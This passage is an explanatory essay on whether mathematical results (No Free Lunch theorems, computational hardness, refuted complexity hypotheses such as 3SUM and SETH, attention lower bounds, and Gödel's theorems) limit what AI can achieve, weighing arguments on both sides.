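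The search theorems have equally odd consequences. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, points out that a program that walks downhill to find the lowest point does no better, averaged over all possible landscapes, than one that walks uphill. A landscape here is any assignment of heights to places, and in nearly all of them the height of one place can't be predicted from the height of its neighbour.

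The search result also holds for some sets that leave out possible problems. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, gives the exact condition when all the problems in a set are equally likely. All search methods do equally well on average if and only if shuffling which option has which score, in any problem in the set, always produces a problem that is also in the set. Very few sets meet this condition. In the toy case, the 16 rules can form 65,536 different sets, and only 32 of them meet it. Planning a delivery route doesn't meet it, because swapping two stops usually changes a route's length only a little, and shuffling the lengths among all the routes would destroy that pattern. Igel and Toussaint conclude that the kinds of problem people care about in practice are unlikely to meet the condition.

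### The argument against general intelligence

In December 2025 the theorems came up in a public dispute about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people are specialists who only seem general to themselves, citing their weak chess compared with computers as one sign. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence.

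Hassabis did not dispute the mathematics. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it learns. He argued that a general system has an architecture that could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He regards the human brain and today's large AI models as approximations of such a system.

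Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors developed the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They use No Free Lunch against any definition of AGI that covers every computable task, arguing that no single algorithm is best at all of them and that a system dividing finite energy among infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. They reply to Hassabis that a real brain has limited memory, time and attention, so even if it is roughly a Turing machine, it can handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems".

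Goldfeder and colleagues are right that no finite system can be good at everything computable, but few people who forecast AGI have such a system in mind. Of the seven definitions in their table, they fault only two as infeasible. They reject four others as inconsistent, mainly because those definitions treat human abilities as general, which they think is wrong. That objection is about wording and has no bearing on when AI will match people at the tasks people do. They recommend aiming instead for AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans can do, which is a higher bar than many definitions of AGI. A forecaster could fully accept their use of the theorem without changing a timeline for human-level AI.

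Goldfeder and colleagues also conclude that specialised systems will tend to beat general ones, because a general system uses some of its capacity on unrelated tasks. This assumes that learning one task helps little with another. Averaged over all the problems the theorems cover, it doesn't help at all, but experiments can show whether it helps in practice.

### What real problems have in common

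Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measured how far real data are from the uniform average. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that outputs them. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, but most strings have none much shorter than themselves, and at most one in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more. A labelling rule picked uniformly at random is therefore almost certain to be incompressible, and Goldblum and colleagues proved that on a large enough set of random labels, no model of limited size does noticeably better than guessing.

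Real labels were highly compressible. The researchers trained neural networks on collections of tables and photographs, then used the networks' predictions to encode the correct labels in fewer bits. Even with the compressed network and the decoding program included, the total was much smaller than the plain labels for the photographs and for most of the tables. Random labels could almost never be compressed this much.

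They also found that different kinds of data share structure. They arranged tables about advertisement clicks and airline delays as pictures and gave them to networks designed for images. Although the tables have no spatial pattern to exploit, the networks fitted the correct labels more readily than random labels, and the researchers could prove that much of the networks' accuracy would carry over to new cases. In another test, GPT-3 assigned much higher probability to number sequences with short descriptions than to more complex ones. This tendency was stronger in larger versions and appeared to some degree even in untrained models with random weights.

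This is evidence against the premise that tasks have little in common, and so is the history of the field. Engineers used to build separate methods for recognising objects, translating text and analysing tables, but transformers have replaced many of them. Specialised methods may still work better in particular cases, but No Free Lunch gives no reason to expect that they will in general.

Wolpert agrees that the uniform average is a tool for comparing algorithms, not a description of the world. But he warns people who dismiss the theorems on this ground that showing real problems aren't uniformly random doesn't show which algorithm suits them. A learner succeeds to the extent that its built-in assumptions match the problems it meets, and any learner that gains on some distributions of problems must lose on others.

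Wolpert's example is cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing the method that predicts best on data held back from training. He imagines a scientist who always chooses the method that predicts worst on that data. Averaged over all possible problems, this scientist does as well as everyone else. Nobody would adopt this policy, even though no one has managed to state formally what assumption about the world makes it a bad one.

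*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) considers the suggestion that simple models predict well because the world is simple, and concludes that this "does not appear to take us very far". One problem is that a rule may be short in one language and long in another, so the choice of language is itself an assumption. Ebtekar and colleagues respond by measuring a program's length relative to the learner, not counting anything the learner already knows or can look up. They define an ideal learner that favours programs that are short by this measure, and prove that another predictor can beat it only to the extent that the other predictor's code already contains information about the answers. No computer can run the ideal learner, and the evidence that current AI systems approximate it is still preliminary.

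A forecaster can leave much of this dispute to philosophers. To predict whether AI will acquire an ability, it is enough to know whether the assumptions built into current methods suit tasks that require it, and results on new tasks are evidence of whether they do. The theorems still imply that success on some tasks does not guarantee success on tasks with a different structure.

### Hard problems that people solve anyway

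A variant of No Free Lunch in a standard textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David states that every learner does badly on some task that another learner does perfectly. This is a claim about the worst task for each learner, not an average over all tasks. Hardness results such as NP-hardness have the same form, with inputs in place of tasks. Several problems that AI researchers care about are hard in this sense, and progress on them has differed greatly from what the theorems might suggest.

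In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that training a neural network with only three units is NP-complete, which means that it is NP-hard and that a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. The task is to decide whether some choice of weights makes the network fit every training example exactly. The units switch abruptly between two outputs, and the number of inputs may grow without limit. The proof doesn't rule out training networks with billions of weights in practice, because engineers don't need a perfect fit or the smallest possible network, and extra units often make training easier. Blum and Rivest described a case in which switching to a more powerful network removed the difficulty.

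The result for Go is stronger because it needs no unproved assumption. J. M. Robson proved in 1983 that any method that can work out the winner from every position, on boards of every size, needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the board. But people play on a 19-by-19 board, and a player can win by finding better moves than the opponent, even if those moves aren't perfect. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in 2016.

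Protein folding followed a similar course. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the lowest-energy fold is NP-complete in a simplified model that represents proteins as chains of two kinds of bead on a cubic grid. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many natural proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. It drew on known structures and on related proteins in other species. Natural proteins are also unusually easy cases, because a chain that can't fold reliably into a working shape is of little use to an organism. AlphaFold 2 could therefore meet biologists' needs without solving the grid model for every chain.

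The travelling-salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start, allows a more exact comparison. For 85,900 cities the number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits, but researchers have found the shortest route and proved that none is shorter. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, gives this example and a larger one, a world tour of 1,904,711 places. By 2007 researchers had found a world tour at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. They could establish this without knowing the shortest tour, by proving a minimum length for any tour and comparing theirs with it.

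### Ways round worst-case hardness

Gwern wrote the essay in reply to people who expect computational complexity to keep AI weak. One of them, the technologist Nathan Myhrvold, argued that people who work on computationally hard problems "need never fear for lack of work", and in the same passage mentioned that computers play superhuman chess and Go. As Gwern points out, those games are hard in just the way that Myhrvold had in mind. The essay lists seven ways round a hardness result, roughly from the least to the most useful in practice:

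- Look for a gap in the theorem. It may assume an ordinary computer where a quantum computer would be faster, or depend on a conjecture that turns out to be false.
- Use random choices. A randomised method sometimes gives a wrong answer or none, but a few repetitions can make an error less likely than a hardware fault.
- Aim at typical inputs. The sorting method Quicksort is slower than merge sort in the worst case, but it is usually faster.
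- Specialise. Any method that sorts by comparing pairs of items needs about n log n steps for n items, but a method that uses the digits of numbers can need only about n.
- Accept an answer that is nearly the best, as with the world tour. The last fraction of a per cent can take an enormous amount of computation.
- Change the problem. Warehouse operators put lines or barcodes on the floor so that robots don't have to find their way by sight.
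- Do tasks that people can't or won't do, such as estimating where in the world a photograph was taken from its contents alone.

Gwern adds that complexity theory deliberately ignores constant factors, such as hardware speed and code quality, so two agents facing the same growth curve may still differ greatly in what they can do. The essay quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who observed that machines could outdo people without solving every hard problem quickly, as long as their imperfect methods were better than the ones we evolved.

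The post *10 quick takes about AGI* asserts that complexity theory "does not say anything practical" about the limits of AI or human abilities, since its results mainly concern fully general solutions as problems become very large. By contrast, the investor Adams (2026) argues in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* that fears about superintelligence rest on a word without a technical definition, and that complexity theory offers a real notion of hardness and a firmer basis for judging what AI can do.

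Adams has a point, because most of Gwern's workarounds give up exactness, generality or a guarantee. Faster hardware also does little to offset exponential growth. If a method has to try every combination of yes-or-no choices, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more choices. The writer Ramez Naam, whose argument against a sudden explosion of machine intelligence Gwern also criticises, gives the example of computational chemists, who have trillions of times more computing power per dollar than in the 1950s and still find their simulations hard. They manage by using approximations.

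Worst cases also matter more when somebody is looking for them. An attacker who can choose Quicksort's input can make it run very slowly, and encryption designers choose problems that are hard for typical keys as well as rare ones. Even then, the attacker may have an easier route. Gwern describes how the US National Security Agency got round encryption by intercepting hardware, stealing keys and tapping cables, usually without solving the mathematical problem.

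Complexity theory gives good reason to doubt that any AI will find provably perfect answers to every large scheduling or design problem. It is much weaker evidence that AI will do worse than people, who face the same hard problems with slower hardware and also settle for answers that are good enough.

### The claim that learning human behaviour is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, apply worst-case hardness to the process of building AI. They say they have formally proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They conclude that anything engineers produce in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that only appears to resemble a mind.

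The proof concerns a fictional engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She has error-free examples of human behaviour and may use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Each example is a pair (s, b), where s is a situation and b is something a person might do in it. Dr Ingenia draws these pairs from a distribution D and looks for a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that

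Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ is the set of behaviours that a person might show in situation s, and n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the success rate of a random guess. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of n. Dr Ingenia may also fail most of the time, as long as her chance of success shrinks no faster than that. Van Rooij and colleagues call this task AI-by-Learning. They made its requirements very weak on purpose, because if even a program slightly better than guessing is out of reach, a human-like one must be too.

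The proof works by reduction. It shows that a fast method for one problem would also solve another that is already known to be hard. The hard problem is Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives sample bit strings, each labeled 0 or 1, and a promise that either some efficient program of at most a given size predicts every label, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to tell which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, subject to the usual unproved assumptions about NP-hard problems.

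1. Suppose that a learning method M solves AI-by-Learning quickly.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance, and give M its samples as if they were situations and behaviours.
3. Test the program that M produces on fresh samples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program does noticeably better than chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

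If a perfect program exists, at least some runs of M will produce a program that beats chance. If no program beats chance, M cannot produce one. The procedure would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's theorem, so no such M exists.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that current AI systems must be "wrong in exponentially many situations", however impressive they seem, and that anybody who finds them human-like has not tested them critically enough. They also argue that building separate abilities and joining them together can't work, because that would be a fast method for building the whole. Radboud University repeated in its publicity the claim that engineers could make a decoy at best. The claim that AGI can't be based on machine learning also reached the Humanist mailing list for scholars in the digital humanities, in a message titled *AI and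 ML*. Its writer, who admitted to being less than comfortable with complexity theory, was "unable to find a fault in that proof".

The second step is faulty because D has two meanings, as Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce AI-by-Learning with D as the distribution of human behaviour, but when they give the learning method M the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, D is any distribution that a fast process can sample from. A method that learns human behaviour well might fail completely on those samples, so its existence would not contradict Hirahara's theorem. The reduction works if M has to learn from every such distribution, but then their theorem is about learning arbitrary functions from examples, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some functions are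 easy to compute but very hard to learn.

Nothing in the proof's mathematics refers to people except the name of the distribution, so Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by subject. The same steps would then show that no method can learn to classify the photographs, but a neural network did so in 2012. Guerzhoy's second example is telling whether an image's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale. The proof would rule this out too, although it is easy for images of any size. This example therefore avoids the possible objection that ImageNet is a fixed collection, while intractability concerns what happens as problems grow.

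The same mistake undermines the claim that the theorem gives a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Perfect data and a low standard for success make Dr Ingenia's job easier than a real engineer's, but having to handle any distribution makes it harder, and nobody has shown that the simplifications outweigh that added difficulty. Guerzhoy compares the argument to claiming that one particular logic puzzle is hard because puzzles of that type are NP-complete, although some of those puzzles have a structure that makes them easy.

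Guerzhoy's rebuttal appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the original paper. Van Rooij and Guest have since restated their conclusion to psychologists. Van Rooij has also stressed that the distribution in the theorem is not completely arbitrary, since a fast process has to be able to generate it. Human behaviour presumably meets this condition if the mind is a kind of computer. But so do many behaviours that nobody has observed in people, such as responding to every situation with the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles data until it looks random. Some behaviours that meet the condition are unlearnable, but that doesn't show that human behaviour is one of them.

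A better defence, from van Rooij and colleagues, is that people can deal with an unlimited variety of situations and can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper. Records of human behaviour might then include the results of algorithms that nobody could learn from examples. Guerzhoy finds several difficulties with this defence. Human working memory is small, so people write down the steps of a long calculation, and a learner that sees those steps has a much easier task. Leaving the steps out makes the problem artificial, like asking a learner to predict an encrypted message without the key. People also mostly carry out algorithms that somebody has already described, often in code that could be part of the training data.

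Any repaired proof would need a mathematical definition of human behaviour, which doesn't exist. It would also have to address the point behind No Free Lunch, that a learner that fails on arbitrary problems can still have assumptions that suit a particular one. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that machines can learn human-level intelligence, and agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable. In the later taxonomy of sceptical arguments, Guerzhoy adds that human-level language arose once through a physical process. If no physical process could produce it in a feasible time, then, unless P = NP, its evolution was exponentially unlikely.

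The theorem's conclusion about people is also easy to compare with experience, because a program would pass by choosing human-like behaviour only slightly more often than a random guess does. Language models predict the next word of human writing far more often than a random choice from their vocabulary would, and they generally do better when they have more of the preceding text. Writing is only part of human behaviour, but van Rooij and colleagues extend their claim to language and reasoning. A program can also be wrong in exponentially many situations without being wrong often. 100 bits can describe about 10³⁰ different situations, so a program that erred in one in a million would still be wrong in about 10²⁴ of them.

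## Limits that rest on unproved assumptions

Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem and the claim that one pass through a transformer can't find paths both hold only if certain problems are as hard as most computer scientists believe. Theorists rely on such assumptions because they have few unconditional results. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, points out that nobody has proved that any problem with quickly checkable solutions needs circuits that grow faster than linearly with the size of the input. In October and November 2026, AI systems helped refute several of the field's best-known assumptions, so forecasters can now see how well this kind of evidence held up.

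### How one hard problem makes another look hard

A conditional lower bound starts with a problem A that people assume to be hard. A reduction quickly turns any case of A into a case of another problem B with the same answer, so if A is hard, B must be too.

The 3SUM problem asks whether three numbers in a list add up to zero. In the list −7, 2, 5, 11 the answer is yes, because −7 + 2 + 5 = 0. A simple method takes each pair of numbers and checks whether the list contains the number that would bring the sum to zero. This takes about n² steps for n numbers. According to the 3SUM hypothesis, no method takes only n^(2−ε) steps for any fixed ε above zero.

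In 1995 Anka Gajentaan and Mark Overmars used 3SUM to argue that some questions about moving a robot are hard. Fischer (2026), in *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems*, works through one of their constructions, in which a long straight rod has to pass through small holes in three parallel, evenly spaced walls. The construction uses an equally hard version of 3SUM in which a, b and c must come from three separate lists. The first wall has a hole at each a, the third wall at each b, and the middle wall at each −c/2. The rod fits through three holes only if the middle one is halfway between the other two, which happens when a + b + c = 0. A fast program for planning the rod's movements would therefore also solve 3SUM quickly.

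While 3SUM seemed hard, the reduction was evidence that no fast planner exists. But the reduction is also an algorithm, because anyone who found a fast planner could solve 3SUM by building the walls and running the planner. It doesn't work in the other direction, so a fast method for 3SUM doesn't help plan the robot's route. It only removes the reason for thinking that the robot's problem is hard.

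### Why people trusted the two hypotheses

The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest distance between every two points in a network. If the road from A to B is 4 km long, the road from B to C is 3 km, and the direct road from A to C is 9 km, then the shortest distance from A to C is 7 km, through B. The textbook method checks, for each point in turn, whether going through it shortens the route between each pair of points, which takes about n³ steps for n points. The corresponding hypothesis was that no method can solve the problem in n^(3−ε) steps for any fixed ε > 0.

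Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, describe why these hypotheses seemed safe. After decades of work, the best algorithms had improved on the textbook methods by less than any fixed power of n. Reductions also tied each problem to many others, such as comparing tree-shaped data or finding the second-shortest route, so years of failure on all of them seemed to support the hypotheses. Both problems also reduce to a problem about triangles in sparse networks, which many researchers came to consider one of the most reliably hard in the field.

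Researchers also proved limits for restricted kinds of algorithm. One proof shows that 3SUM needs about n² comparisons if each may involve only three of the numbers. But in 2019 other researchers proved that about n(log n)² comparisons are enough if each may involve six. That result did not give a fast algorithm, because it doesn't count the work of choosing the comparisons, but it suggested that the restriction mattered.

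### What Claude found

The discovery began when an Anthropic employee asked an internal version of Claude to check and improve some cryptographic constructions whose security depended on a related problem being hard. Claude instead found a faster algorithm for that problem, first for typical cases and then for all cases. The session used 16 million tokens of output and no human input. Anthropic gave the algorithm to Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams in September 2026, and they simplified and extended it.

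The algorithm works on a network with two large groups of N points each and a small middle group of D points. For certain pairs with one point from each large group, it counts the middle points connected to both. This is the same as calculating selected entries in the product of two matrices. Multiplying the matrices in full takes at least N² steps, because the product has N² entries to write down. Calculating only the wanted entries one by one takes even longer if there are about N²/√D of them.

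Fast matrix multiplication repeatedly applies a small algebraic identity, producing a branching tree of smaller calculations. Claude's algorithm starts from a version that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 and skips every branch that contributes only to unwanted entries. This saves a lot of work because many wanted entries share the same branches. For small enough D, the algorithm takes about N²/D^0.063 steps. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar ideas with other identities, without success.

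People had published reductions as evidence that certain problems were hard, and those same reductions then turned this algorithm into faster algorithms for the original problems. 3SUM takes at most about n^1.9992 steps for whole numbers of reasonable size, and all-pairs shortest paths takes about n^2.9995. Claude checked the main results in Lean.

Both hypotheses are therefore false, but the new algorithms will not make route planners faster. For a billion numbers, n^0.0008 is about 1.017, so the new 3SUM exponent would save less than 2% of the running time even if each step took the same time as before. Halving the running time would require a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers. Each algorithm also has a fixed multiplier that its inventors call enormous, so the old methods remain faster on any input that a computer could store.

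### What fell, what stood, and for how long

Problems that reduce both to and from 3SUM or shortest paths now have slightly faster algorithms too. For problems with a reduction in only one direction, such as deciding whether three of n points lie on a line, it is an open question again whether a faster algorithm exists. In an October note, Fischer described many of the old lower bounds as "vacuous" because the reductions are still correct but no longer give any evidence of hardness.

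The unconditional bounds for restricted algorithms are also still true. The proof that 3SUM needs n² three-number comparisons doesn't apply to an algorithm that scrambles the numbers and multiplies matrices. A 1970 proof that shortest paths need n³ operations doesn't apply to it either, because that proof covers only programs that add distances and take the smaller of two.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams did not refute two other major hypotheses. One is about Orthogonal Vectors, the problem of deciding whether a collection of lists of zeros and ones contains two lists that never have a 1 in the same place. The other, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), is about satisfiability. It states that as each condition is allowed to involve more of the n true-or-false variables, the running time of the best possible method gets as close as one likes to that of trying all 2ⁿ combinations.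 They gave reasons to think that these two problems were different from the earlier ones, including that nobody knew of a comparable shortcut for them in more powerful models of computation.

Three weeks later, on October 26, OpenAI announced an algorithm that refuted SETH, and Anthropic independently announced another. Both also refuted the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), that even when each condition involves only three variables, solving the problem requires time 2^(εn) for some fixed ε > 0. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the running time as 2^O(n log log n/√log n), only slightly better than exponential.

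| Hypothesis | Claimed minimum | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | n² | False |
| All-pairs shortest paths | n³ | False |
| ETH and SETH | 2^(εn), and close to 2ⁿ | False |
| Four evenly spaced numbers in a set drawn from 1 to N | N² | False |
| Orthogonal Vectors | n² | Open |
| Satisfiability Hypothesis, for a formula of length L | More than 2^(L^(1−ε)) | Open |
| P ≠ NP | More than any fixed power of n | Open |

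These algorithms are even less practical than the one for 3SUM. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the paper's settings that the fastest version tries every combination unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and conditions. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's general approach gains nothing below about 2^6000 variables, even with better settings.

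Fischer had meanwhile tried to restore some of the lost bounds. The October note shows that nineteen geometric problems, including the one about the rod, stay hard if finding four or more evenly spaced numbers in a set is hard. The proof is almost the same, with more walls added. Fischer thought this assumption looked safer because the algebraic methods behind the 3SUM result had never worked on problems that multiply four inputs together instead of three.

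By November that was false too. Fischer (2026), in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, used ChatGPT and Claude to find a faster algorithm for a problem about groups of points in generalised networks, and a known reduction extended it to evenly spaced numbers. Two theorems had suggested that algebra couldn't help. The first covers methods that multiply one combination of each input and add up the results. The second also covers methods with intermediate products, but only if they combine the inputs in one fixed order. The new algorithm splits the calculation into many parts and uses the faster of two orders for each, which neither theorem rules out. In the simplest case, it reduces the running time from n⁴ to n^3.99999.

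Also in November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) presented a 3SUM algorithm that takes about five pages to explain. It writes numbers in binary and treats each as the set of positions where it has a 1. For example, 5 is 101 and 2 is 010. They have no 1 in the same position, so combining the two sets gives 111, which is 7, their sum. Randomly scrambling the numbers many times makes it likely that any given pair will have no 1 in the same position at least once. The rest of the method uses a counting technique from 2010. The same approach works for sums of five, seven or any larger odd number of terms, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams had listed as open.

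So some of the apparent evidence of hardness showed only that nobody had combined the right known techniques. This is a reason to put less trust in decades of failed attempts when AI systems can search much more widely than people have. But it doesn't show that these problems are easy. Brunner and colleagues show that many bounds based on ETH still hold, with a slightly smaller exponent, under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. For example, ETH implied that finding a round trip through all n points of a flat network takes about 2^√n steps. The Satisfiability Hypothesis still rules out doing it in 2^(n^0.49) steps.

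The refuted hypotheses were fragile because each claimed that an exponent could not fall at all. A forecaster who used them to predict that large problems would continue to require a lot of computation would still be right.

### Is attention bound to be slow?

Some claims about the limits of language models rest on the same assumptions. Attention compares every token with every other, so its running time grows with the square of the text's length, and developers would like a method whose running time grows more slowly. Josh Alman and Zhao Song showed in 2023 that whether one exists depends on the size of the numbers being compared, as Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) explain in *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard*. If the numbers are small enough, a nearly linear-time method gives very accurate results. If they are above a certain size and SETH is true, no method that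 takes n^(2−ε) steps can guarantee very high accuracy on every input.

That left room for a fast method with a modest error. Haverbeck and colleagues ruled this out in September 2026, again assuming SETH. If the values that attention averages lie between 0 and 1, a program that always answers ½ is never wrong by more than ½. They proved that no substantially faster method can guarantee a smaller error on all inputs.

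A month later, SETH turned out to be false. These bounds may still hold, because they don't depend on the full strength of SETH. *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (2025) derives its own bounds in steps, from SETH to Orthogonal Vectors, then to finding the pair of vectors with the largest product, and finally to attention. The last steps don't depend on the first, and *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026) states a quadratic bound that assumes only that Orthogonal Vectors is hard. Haverbeck and colleagues rely on a theorem about close pairs of vectors, which they quote as assuming SETH, so someone would have to check that it can also be proved from the hardness of Orthogonal Vectors.

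Other bounds have lost more of their support. *Poly-attention* (2026) studies versions of attention that compare three or more tokens at once. Some of its bounds assume that it is hard to meet as many conditions as possible, but Fischer's November algorithm beats exhaustive search on that problem. Alman and Vassilevska Williams report that their result also removes part of the support for a bound on updating attention when the text changes.

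The unconditional results for Orthogonal Vectors cover only restricted models. Daniel Kane and Ryan Williams proved the hypothesis in 2019 for formulas, which are circuits that use each intermediate result only once. Chukhin proved that circuits with a fixed number of layers of AND and OR gates need nearly n² gates, if the vectors are long enough. But 3SUM also had strong bounds for restricted models, and they turned out to be weak evidence about algorithms in general.

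Alman and Hantao Yu argued in 2024 that if Orthogonal Vectors needs n² steps, no model that runs in less time can reliably find the most similar pair in a large collection of documents, whatever its design. This is a sound objection to claims that a faster mechanism can replace attention without any loss. AI could still compare documents by using quadratic time or calling a program that does. The bounds also concern the worst inputs, and Haverbeck and colleagues note that fast approximations can work well on typical ones. For a forecaster, these theorems bear on how much computation it takes to process long texts, not on which abilities AI can acquire.

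### Evolution and the assumption that P ≠ NP

P ≠ NP is the unproved assumption that no algorithm can solve satisfiability on all inputs in time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. It is much weaker than the assumptions that failed in 2026, because it doesn't specify an exponent. The new satisfiability algorithms don't contradict it, since their running time still grows far faster than any fixed power of the input's length. Claims that human-level AI is intractable generally need P ≠ NP or something stronger.

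Guerzhoy argues that assuming P ≠ NP in this context may beg the question, because a physical process did produce a creature with human-level language. If producing one is intractable as long as P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. Guerzhoy finds P = NP easier to believe, since a minority of researchers already take it seriously.

A sceptic's third choice is to give up the claim that producing such a creature is intractable. That is the more natural conclusion, because evolution's success is hardly evidence against P ≠ NP. Intractability describes how the computation required grows as problems get larger without limit, while evolution produced one species with a brain of a certain size. Similarly, solving one large puzzle doesn't show that all puzzles of that kind are easy.

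Even then, there are two weak points. The first, which Guerzhoy mentions, is a selection effect. Only creatures with language can ask how language arose, so they will find that it arose on their planet however unlikely that was. In a large enough universe, our existence is weak evidence about the odds. Children are better evidence, because nearly all of them learn a language within a few years, and no selection effect explains that. The second weak point is that children start with a brain that evolution had already shaped. Their success shows that the learning is feasible with such a brain, but not how hard it was for evolution to produce one.

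The second is that evolution solved a different problem from the one in van Rooij and colleagues' theorem. It didn't learn from recorded examples of human behaviour, so its success doesn't directly contradict a proof about learning from examples. That success does count against their broader claim that human-level cognition is intractable to create by any method, because engineers could in principle copy the process. Engineers also have a vast written record of how people use language, which evolution lacked.

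The fact that evolution produced human intelligence gives forecasters a reason to reject the claim that human-level AI is impossible in principle. It gives them almost no help in estimating when such AI will arrive, because evolution took billions of years and used an entire planet, and nobody knows how much of that was necessary.

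## Limits applied to mathematical reasoning

The argument from evolution assumes that a computer could in principle do whatever a brain does. Some philosophers and mathematicians deny this because of two theorems that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. If these critics are right, no computer will ever have the full mathematical ability of a person. Guerzhoy notes that people still use this argument against language models. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (Bui, 2025) draws on it to argue that AGI can't emerge from current kinds of neural network at any scale, although the paper also has an appendix titled as an argument against it.

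### Gödel's two theorems

Both theorems are about formal systems. A formal system has axioms, which are its starting assumptions, and rules for deriving further statements from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation.

The first theorem, as J. Barkley Rosser improved it in 1936, states that a formal system is incomplete if it meets three conditions:

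- it is consistent;
- a computer program could list its axioms;
- it can carry out a certain amount of whole-number arithmetic, with both addition and multiplication.

The second theorem states that such a system can't prove its own consistency. The standard proofs of this one require slightly more arithmetic.

Gödel gave every statement and every proof a code number, which turned statements about proofs into statements about numbers. He then constructed a statement G that amounts to "this system does not prove G". If the system proved G, some number would be the code of that proof, and the system could confirm this by calculation, which would prove that G is false. A consistent system can't prove both G and its negation, so it doesn't prove G, and G is therefore true. Gödel needed a slightly stronger assumption than consistency to show that the system can't disprove G either, and Rosser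 avoided that assumption by using a different statement.

This reasoning is simple enough to carry out within the system, so the system can prove "if this system is consistent, then G". If it could also prove its own consistency, it would prove G, which a consistent system cannot do. A consistent system therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is the second theorem.

The theorem does not hold if any of the three conditions is dropped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* gives examples of complete systems that contain too little whole-number arithmetic, including Euclidean geometry and arithmetic with addition but no multiplication. An inconsistent system is also complete, but only because it proves everything. The set of all true statements of arithmetic is consistent and complete, but no program can list it.

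The first theorem applies to one system at a time. A larger system can always prove G, if only by adding G as an axiom, so the theorem does not show that some truths can never be proved at all, though people often read it that way. Still, even ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are enough for all ordinary mathematics, leaves some truths of arithmetic unproved. Proving them would take axioms beyond the ones mathematicians now generally accept.

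### Lucas's argument that minds are not machines

John Lucas, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961) that Gödel's first incompleteness theorem proves that minds can't be explained as machines. His argument has four steps.

1. A machine has a definite number of parts and types of operation. Somebody could therefore describe it as a formal system whose theorems are the statements that the machine can produce as true.
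2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, there is a true statement G that it can't produce.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
4. The person can therefore do something that the machine can't. This holds for every machine, so no machine is a complete model of a mind.

Adding the unprovable statement G to the machine's axioms doesn't remove the limit, because the enlarged machine has a new unprovable statement. Even a machine that keeps adding such statements forever follows a finite rule, so Gödel's method produces another statement that it can't prove.

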